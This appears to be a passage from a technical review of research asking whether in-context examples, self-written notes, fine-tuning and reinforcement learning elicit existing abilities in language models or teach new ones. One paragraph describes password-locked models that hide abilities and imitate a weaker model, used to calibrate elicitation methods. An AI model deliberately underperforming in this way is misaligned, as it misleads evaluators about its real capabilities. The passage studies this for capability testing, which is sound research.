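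Other changes hurt performance more. When the example texts came from an unrelated source, most of the models tested scored 3 to 16 points lower. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were available. Using more than eight examples improved scores little further, as one would expect if the model only had to recognise the task.

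Random labels can show that a model doesn't need correct pairs of text and label, but not whether it could use them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this by swapping the labels in the examples, marking good reviews negative and bad ones positive. Swapped labels contain as much information as correct ones. A model that learns from them will call good reviews negative, so its accuracy against the true labels will fall below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer, while small models hardly changed their answers.

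Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. Part of their argument is circular, because they count all the GPT-3 models as small because they behave alike, even though the largest has 175 billion weights. The size of text-davinci-002 was also not public. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since they differ in size but had the same training data. In one task, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". The PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better.

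Further training on tasks phrased as instructions improved PaLM's accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model. But when the labels were swapped, the instruction-trained models' accuracy never fell below chance, whereas ordinary PaLM's fell as low as 31%. A model that ignores swapped labels may therefore still be able to learn from examples. It may be treating the labels as mistakes, as a person might if they saw a glowing review labelled negative.

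### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two explanations. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. A model that only recognises tasks makes the same prediction however the evaluator pairs the texts xᵢ with the labels yᵢ:

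p(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new text and y its label. The left side depends on the pairs, and the right side only on which texts and which labels appear. Pan and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | Labels in the examples | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| Random | The usual labels, assigned at random | Recognition |
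| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently, with no description of the task | Learning |

The experiments used 16 sets of classification questions and three families of models. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, scored about ten points above chance. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones.

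The largest GPT-3 model learned new labels in this experiment, although its accuracy did not fall below chance in the swapped-label test. The results are compatible because an abstract label doesn't conflict with anything the model has already learned.

The models learned only a modest amount from abstract labels, however. A model that marks good reviews "1" and bad ones "0" still judges reviews with a skill from training, and learns from the examples which number goes with which verdict. There are two possible pairings, so this is one bit of information. With six categories there are 720 possible pairings, or about 9.5 bits. In Dietterich's terms the pairing is new knowledge, since the model could not have deduced it from what it already knew, but it adds very little skill. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition. One of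 Wei and colleagues' tests is harder to explain that way, because the models classified lists of numbers by a linear rule and the labels did not correspond to a familiar quality such as sentiment.

Later work found both processes too. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, report that predictions almost always depend on the labels and that models can learn truly novel tasks from examples, though they struggle to fully overcome preferences from training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used a mathematical proof to reach a conclusion closer to that of Min and colleagues, that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their proof assumes that the training text is a mixture of tasks and covers only those tasks, so it doesn't establish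 what happens with others.

### Tests with artificial languages

Sentiment is a poor subject for such experiments because every language model has already learned a lot about it in training. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine formal tasks with artificial alphabets, including deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether a path leads out of a maze, and how much credit is left in a vending machine. Four models made 1.89 million predictions each, with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

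Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, whereas Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy with many examples was nearly as high as with real instructions, and sometimes equal. This is because, in the mathematics of the set-up, each example contributes one factor to the model's estimate of the answer and the instructions contribute one in total, so the instructions' share shrinks as examples are added. In these tasks the models evidently got a good deal from the examples themselves.

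The models' accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%. In half the tasks, simple statistical methods such as decision trees beat the models' average, so the examples contained patterns that the models missed.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. De Wynter's definition of learning is strict. It requires a learner to keep its error rate low even when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the examples. By that standard, the database agent whose note about cents misled it in another shop had not learned. De Wynter also tested older models, the newest being GPT-4o and Phi-3.5, and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results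 are weak evidence about frontier systems in late 2026.

Whether a model recognises or learns may depend on how it was trained, so there may be no single answer for all language models. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), whether in-context learning stays tied to the training tasks can depend on whether the variety of those tasks reaches a critical level. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that models with more of this competition are worse at in-context learning.

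### A program for the Game of 24

As with examples, it can be unclear whether notes that a model writes for itself reveal an ability or teach one. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. For example, 7, 7, 8 and 11 can be combined as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles. It solved 10% of them when it took each one separately and 99% when it could keep notes.

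The system uses the same model as solver and curator. The solver reads the notes and answers the puzzle, and the curator decides which methods to keep and rewrites the notes. The model gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. In the version that reached 99%, the system also retrieves the three most similar earlier puzzles with their answers, and the curator updates the notes before the solver starts.

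Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination of numbers and operations. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 expressions (24 orders × 64 choices of operators × 5 ways of placing the brackets), which a computer can check almost instantly. The program went into the notes, and GPT-4o reused it from then on. GPT-4o scored 99 out of 100, so it failed only one puzzle and must have found the method within the first few.

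Suzgun and colleagues ran several comparisons that help to show what the notes contributed (all figures are percentages):

| Condition | GPT-4o, Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | GPT-4o, equations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 12 | 50 | 44.8 |
| Full instructions, empty notes | 19 | 10 | 88 | 56.4 |
| Retrieved answers, no curated notes | 6 | 11 | 100 | 60.4 |
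| Curated notes | 93 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Curated notes and retrieval | 99 | 14 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

The second row is the important baseline because its instructions already explain how to write and run Python code. Even with this tool, GPT-4o solved only 19% of the puzzles without notes. Past answers alone did not help, perhaps because most were failed attempts to do the arithmetic without code.

GPT-4o could clearly write the program before it had any notes, because it did so during the test with its weights unchanged and no outside help. Without notes it seems rarely to have thought of doing so. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that the program always works and that GPT-4o solves 10% of puzzles by hand. If it writes the program for a share q of the puzzles, then:

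q + 0.10 × (1 − q) = 0.19

This gives q = 0.10. On these assumptions, GPT-4o used the right method about one time in ten without the notes and nearly every time with them. The same arithmetic applies in Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, where training can raise how often a model attempts a task without changing how often an attempt succeeds.

GPT-4o could have matched its success with the notes by making more attempts without them. If it had an independent 19% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt with empty notes, it would solve about 99% of the puzzles with 22 attempts at each. It could check each expression by simple arithmetic. On a plot of success against budget, the notes would then shift the curve to the left without raising its maximum.

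So GPT-4o acquired a habit of using an ability it already had. The system, which includes the notes, acquired a capability in the sense used earlier, since experience made it solve new puzzles reliably with a single answer each. The natural control for testing what GPT-4o itself learned to do is a run with empty notes and one extra sentence in the prompt, telling it to write a program that tries every combination. If that run also scored 99%, the sentence would have been as effective as all of the system's experience.

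Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results support this reading. In the Game of 24, it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and gained almost nothing from its notes. But in the equation task, where the goal is to fill in missing operators (1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6), it stored a routine for finding them and reached 100%. It almost certainly had the programming skill for the Game of 24 too, but did not choose to use it there.

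The equation task also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. GPT-4o rose from 50% to 100%, but 38 of those 50 points came from better instructions, before it had any notes. On the 30 questions in the 2024 papers of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7 right (23.3%) with a plain prompt, 11 with full instructions and 15 (50%) with notes. Compared with full instructions, the notes added four correct answers, a much weaker result than the doubling that the paper's summary reports.

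Notes of this kind can't contain much information from outside the model. The curator sees new questions and the output of its own programs, but no correct answers, so nearly everything it writes down is something the model already knew or could work out. The database agent's note about cents, by contrast, came from outside. Suzgun and colleagues say that their method does "not fix foundational gaps in reasoning". GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worse on the 2024 AIME with notes than with a plain prompt because it solved too few problems to fill its notes with good methods. A stronger model's notes might help, but transferring notes between models produced mixed results.

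### Measuring what training adds

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often improves performance a great deal. It may elicit an ability the model had but did not show, or teach one it lacked, and this difference can be measured. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score.

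One approach is to restrict how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen weights and leaving the rest as they were. The result is then a share of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings:

share recovered = (score with a few trained weights − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

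Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Between these two ranges, the share recovered followed a logistic curve. The pattern held across tasks and model families, including reasoning models.

So few weights are unlikely to hold a new skill. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. Half the benefit of fine-tuning therefore sometimes fits into a short message, which could tell the model what to do but could scarcely teach it science or arithmetic. The 95% figure is less conclusive, because 10,000 weights can hold 20,000 bytes, or some 3,000 words, which is enough to teach a good deal. The paper claims only "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

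Donoway and colleagues measure the information that training adds more directly. Before the model trains on an example, the evaluator records how surprised it is by the correct answer. An answer to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an even guess costs 1 bit and a near certainty costs almost nothing. The evaluator adds up these costs over all n examples and subtracts what n new examples would cost the finished model:

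excess description length = Σᵢ (cost of example i before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new example after training)

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both reach 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its total loss is 10.9 bits. Subtracting 10 bits, the total for 100 examples at 0.1 each, leaves an excess of 0.9. The second improves steadily, so its total is about 55 bits and its excess is about 45. The models have the same scores before and after, but the second took in about fifty times as much information. If the answers are random, the excess is zero on average, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

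*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic to science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and in many cases takes only the few bits in a single example. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. This matters for safety testing because someone with very few resources might be able to elicit a dangerous ability the model already has.

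But a small amount of information can also teach. A six-digit safe combination is only about 20 bits, and learning it lets somebody open a safe they couldn't open before. Donoway and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one example rules out every possible rule but one. If there were 1,024 possible rules, that removes 10 bits of uncertainty. They use this to explain why elicitation needs so little information. The model has several competences, and the example settles which one to use. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer is right. This explanation fits the addition question, but it is a strange way to describe learning the safe's combination. The measure counts how many bits the model took in, but somebody still has to decide whether those bits selected an old ability or completed a new one.

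The measurement can also err in the other direction. A model that must learn an answer format takes in information unrelated to the ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, since faster and slower methods extract different amounts of information from the same examples.

Some cases fit neither description well. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a model on facts about invented subjects, with grammatical cues that signalled which kind of fact came next. The model did poorly when it had to infer the kind of fact from examples instead. The researchers then fine-tuned it on some of the subjects and kept the others for testing. By the researchers' account, fine-tuning taught the model no new facts about the subjects but gave it "a new access mechanism" for the facts it already had.

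Researchers can calibrate their methods on models whose abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), models show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) uses models with similarly hidden abilities to compare elicitation techniques. Researchers then know that any improvement without the password is elicitation. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that training left unused, so a method that passes this test could still miss abilities in ordinary models.

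### What would count as teaching

The clearest evidence that examples or notes taught a model something is that it succeeds with them on material that could not have been in its training data, and fails without them. Neither result is enough alone. GPT-4o's success at the Game of 24 mostly disappeared without its notes, but programs that search through combinations are common in training data, so the notes may not have taught it the method. A model can also solve a new puzzle without notes by using a method it already knew.

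Evaluators can meet the first condition by choosing facts at random after the model has finished training, such as which column holds the price or which controls in a game move which parts. The coordinates that GPT-6 Astra wrote down while playing ARC-AGI-3 are probably such facts. It is much harder to prove that a system has learned a skill than a fact, because nobody can search a training set for every method equivalent to the one the system used, and a method that looks new may combine several old ones.

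A stateless run checks the second condition when the lesson is in the notes. If the lesson is in the weights, checking that condition requires comparing the trained model with the model before training.

The label experiments suggest falsifying the notes as a further check. For example, the database agent's notes could list electronics prices as being in dollars when they are in cents. If the agent relies on them, its answers about those prices should be a hundred times too high. If its answers stay correct, it is getting the unit from somewhere else, perhaps from a fresh query or from a guess that no camera costs $20,000.

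## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely, without showing it a correct solution. This often greatly raises the share of problems the model gets right on its first try. Researchers disagree about whether the model has gained new abilities or has only become more reliable at what the base model (the model before this training) could already do.

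In the widely used method GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the effect of each answer on the weights depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces a correct answer in only about 15% of groups of eight. Because the model can learn only from solutions it already sometimes finds, there is good reason to doubt that practice alone adds anything new.

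### Success in many attempts

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers give it many attempts at each problem and estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here c of the n sampled answers are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. If the probability p that a model solves a problem in one attempt is known, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

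Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an example with two problems and invented success rates:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. With 21 or more attempts, the base model has the higher average.

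Mean pass@256 can fall even when training adds new abilities. For example, the average would fall if a model learned to solve one problem it couldn't solve before but lost the ability to solve two others. To find out whether training added any abilities, researchers have to compare results on each problem before and after training.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models on maths, coding and questions about images. Most of the models came from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version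 at k = 128. For coding and images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so those comparisons measure only what reinforcement learning added afterwards.

The researchers also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training, both on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
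|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little drop in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four, while pass@1 on the practised problems kept rising. Much of the later training therefore improved the model only on problems it had practised.

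The claim that base models overtake trained ones has a small exception. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, and all six models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These gains are only one to six problems, and the base model already solves 96% of the test, which leaves little room for new abilities to appear.

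Comparing the models problem by problem supports their view more directly. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

They also used perplexity to estimate how likely the base model would be to write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the solutions most predictable to the base model. Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is weak evidence of whether the base model would reach the right answer. A 1,000-token text with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, and one wrong number in it might barely change the perplexity.

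Pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tried. Distillation gives a model solutions it would not have found by itself.

### Lucky answers

A correct final answer may be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Over 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one correct guess is about 64% (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). A model that can narrow the answer down to 50 possibilities and guesses among them has a more than 99% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Guessing also favours models that give more varied answers, and reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied.

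Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school-level arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. On the AIME, it had one for five of six problems, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. These samples are small, but the coding results support the findings. The base models also caught up with the trained models on coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

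Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to a different conclusion by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the pass@k formula but counts a solution only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are correct. They compared a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights to its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

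The advantage was much less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, another competition test, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the competition problems were easy for the base model or were already in its training data, and that training on maths problems with whole-number answers did not prepare a model for Minerva's physics problems.

Another language model judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to read. It judged each solution several times, and the result held whether the researchers required one favourable judgement, a majority or all of them. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, more attempts give a lucky guess more chances to pass, which would tend to help the base model catch up. The judge might also reject valid solutions for being brief, because a solution had to be complete as well as accurate. That would favour a model that writes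 out every step, and could explain some of the gap.

Wen and colleagues also give a proof that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, p the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. With large groups, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned solution is:

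(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But if p is zero, there are no sound solutions to reinforce. The proof therefore accounts for an increase in reasoning that already occurs, and people who doubt that training adds abilities can accept it.

### The same gain without training

If practice only makes a model favour its own best answers, some other way of choosing among those answers should work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a method called power sampling, which aims to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to p⁴, where p is the probability that the base model gives it. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

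Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. The model writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point and writes a new version from there. A rule then keeps the old or the new version, depending on the probability the model assigns to each, and the method never checks whether an answer is right. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next stretch.

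The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a single final answer per question, were:

| | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, a standard way to make the most likely next tokens even more likely, recovered two-thirds of the training gain in maths, while power sampling recovered 87%. Power sampling can do better because it takes account of the probability of the whole solution. Suppose the model starts a solution with step X 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with step Y and then splits evenly between three endings. A low temperature favours Y, the more likely first step, but power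 sampling favours X, because the complete solution through X has a probability of 40% and each of those through Y only 20%.

Power sampling used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling in maths, so a trained model still needs less computation per answer. Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2% on programming with power sampling and 13.4% after reinforcement learning. This gap, the largest in power sampling's favour, is misleading because training on maths had lowered the model's programming score from 21.3%. Still, the maths results show that much of what looks like learned skill on a familiar test can come from choosing better among the answers a base model already gives.

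### Reliable steps and longer solutions

Reliability can itself determine whether a model can solve a long problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, all ten are right only 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). If practice raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. The difference grows quickly with length:

| Steps | Success with 50% per step | Success with 90% per step | Attempts needed for an even chance with 50% per step |
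|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 710 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | about 730,000 |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 4% | about 740 million |

When a model gets better at single steps, it solves five-step problems in fewer attempts. For 30-step problems, the same improvement amounts to a new ability, because nobody will pay for the 740 million attempts needed without it. Heuristics had the same effect in the search programs of the 1980s, where they shortened searches that would otherwise have been too long to finish.

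Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, base their case for new abilities on this arithmetic. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. The problems came from four mathematical systems written in unfamiliar notation, including one based on the integers and another on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. There were 3,200 training problems per system and 800 test problems in total.

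After training, the models solved longer problems that they had not solved before. Success on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The product assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which isn't exactly true because a model may notice a mistake and correct it. But the correlations make it plausible that the models solved longer problems because they got better at single steps. Some skills got worse, including some single operations, because training maximises the average reward and can lower performance on a few problems while raising it on many.

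Whether these abilities are new depends on the success rate required to count a model as capable. Wang and colleagues count a model as incapable if it solves a problem less than about 2.3% of the time, the highest rate at which 128 straight failures would still be reasonably likely. They count it as capable at 12.5% or more, an average of one success in eight attempts. In their example, a model improves from 30% to 70% on each step of a five-step problem. Its success on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%, so it goes from incapable to capable. But with 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, the model would have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once before reinforcement learning, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it already had the ability.

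The paper concedes that practice may add no new knowledge and claims only that reliably combining existing knowledge is a new capability. "Capability" is a sensible word for this in a system that has to give one answer. A stronger claim would require tests on longer problems that the base model would almost certainly fail to solve even in a thousand attempts.

### Problems that never earn a reward

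Practice on single steps helps with a hard problem only if the model sometimes gets each step right. If every attempt at a training problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by first finding the problems slightly too hard for a model to solve.

They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then chose ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher's written solutions to these 20. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed, on problems of suitable difficulty. The model went through this cycle three times, with its limits measured afresh each time. Average pass@256 on two years of the AIME and MATH500, calculated from the published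 scores, was:

| Model | Base | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for every model, by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the effect varied by model, with a rise of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a fall of 15 for Llama. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

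Cai and colleagues report that 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in 256 attempts became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so about 38 problems that the base models had solved must have become unsolved. These counts may not be exact, because for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they include 86 problems that the base model left unsolved, whereas the published percentages imply 53.

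The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Each model was also trained on about 60 of the teacher's solutions over the three rounds, and distillation was already known to extend what a model can do. The main comparison includes no model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning, so how much each method contributed is unknown.

The base scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved no 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256, yet Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge solutions to such problems. Something in the test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores. If there was such a limit, part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within it.

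### A test of several explanations

Most of these studies used different models and tests, so their explanations are hard to compare. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these explanations on the same model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

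| Method | pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Power sampling at selected points | 9.8% | None |
| First word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own likeliest token at selected points | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

In the method that recovered 90.5%, both models predict the most likely next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the base model continues as usual, and if they differ, the trained model's token goes into the answer. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, but each change affected everything the base model generated afterwards. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly the trained model's 6,504.

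The effect of "Alright" is clear elicitation, since one word can't teach a model competition maths. The trained model nearly always starts with this word, and giving it to the base model, with no other help, recovered a third of the gain.

The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. Choosing the base model's own most likely token at the same kinds of places added only 1.5 points. Fixed rules did worse. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. Training seems to have taught the model which continuation to prefer in a particular situation, and none of the rules tested could substitute for that.

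Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the training gain on MATH500 for the three model pairs they tested, which conflicts with Karan and Du's results. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a fairly low temperature, so its starting score already included the gain from lowering the temperature. Longer answers may also matter. Both teams divided the maximum length into 16 stretches and allowed ten revisions per stretch, but Zhang and colleagues set the maximum at 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, which made each stretch more than twice as long. Karan and Du warn that longer stretches need more revisions. The new result shows that this version of power sampling doesn't explain the gain on hard problems, though a more thorough version might do better.

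At large k, the base model with tokens borrowed from the trained model scored higher than either model alone. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the base model could be, since the 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Choosing at random which model writes each whole answer, in proportions that gave about the same pass@1, produced a pass@256 of only 61.5%.

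A trained model's choices can therefore be useful on more problems than its own pass@256 suggests. The loss at large k seems to come partly from how narrowly the trained model uses its choices, so it may not be necessary for higher accuracy. But the combination runs both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues also graded only the final answers, and the combination gave more varied answers than the trained model, so lucky guesses may account for part of its lead. They say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never produce.

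### What a larger budget can settle

Part of the dispute disappears once both sides state how many attempts they allow. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and its trained version solves it once in three. Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could already solve it, and Wang and colleagues would say that training created the capability, but both would predict the same results for any number of attempts k.

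Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with unlimited attempts, so they limit the number of attempts to what is practical. Whether 1,024 attempts are useful depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests can run every program and keep one that passes. Somebody who asks for legal advice can't tell which of 1,024 answers is right, so for them the trained model has an ability that the base model lacks.

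The hand checks suggest that the base model's rare successes usually come from sound reasoning, but the automatic judge suggests that on hard problems they often do not. A larger budget can't resolve this disagreement, but having more people read solutions to more problems could.

The other open question is whether practice alone can teach a model to solve problems that its base version could not solve in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found one coding problem in their sample that might be an example, and the rise in Qwen3-8B's pass@256 under ordinary reinforcement learning also suggests that it can. Wen and colleagues cite one team that reported higher pass@k up to 1,024 attempts after training on maths and code, and another that found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, though with some loss in pass@k at large k. Most published studies use models with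 at most 32 billion weights because this training is expensive, so they may not show what longer training does to the largest models.

Evaluators could test this without millions of attempts by using problems made of many steps. They could measure a base model's success on single steps, use it to predict the success rate on 30-step problems, and then train the model on single steps only. If the predicted rate was one in a billion and the trained model solved 4% of the problems, the base model could not realistically match that result with more attempts. Evaluators would first have to find the temperature and opening words that work best for the base model, because small gains on each step from these settings would also multiply over 30 steps.

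## Repeating a test on later versions and on systems in use

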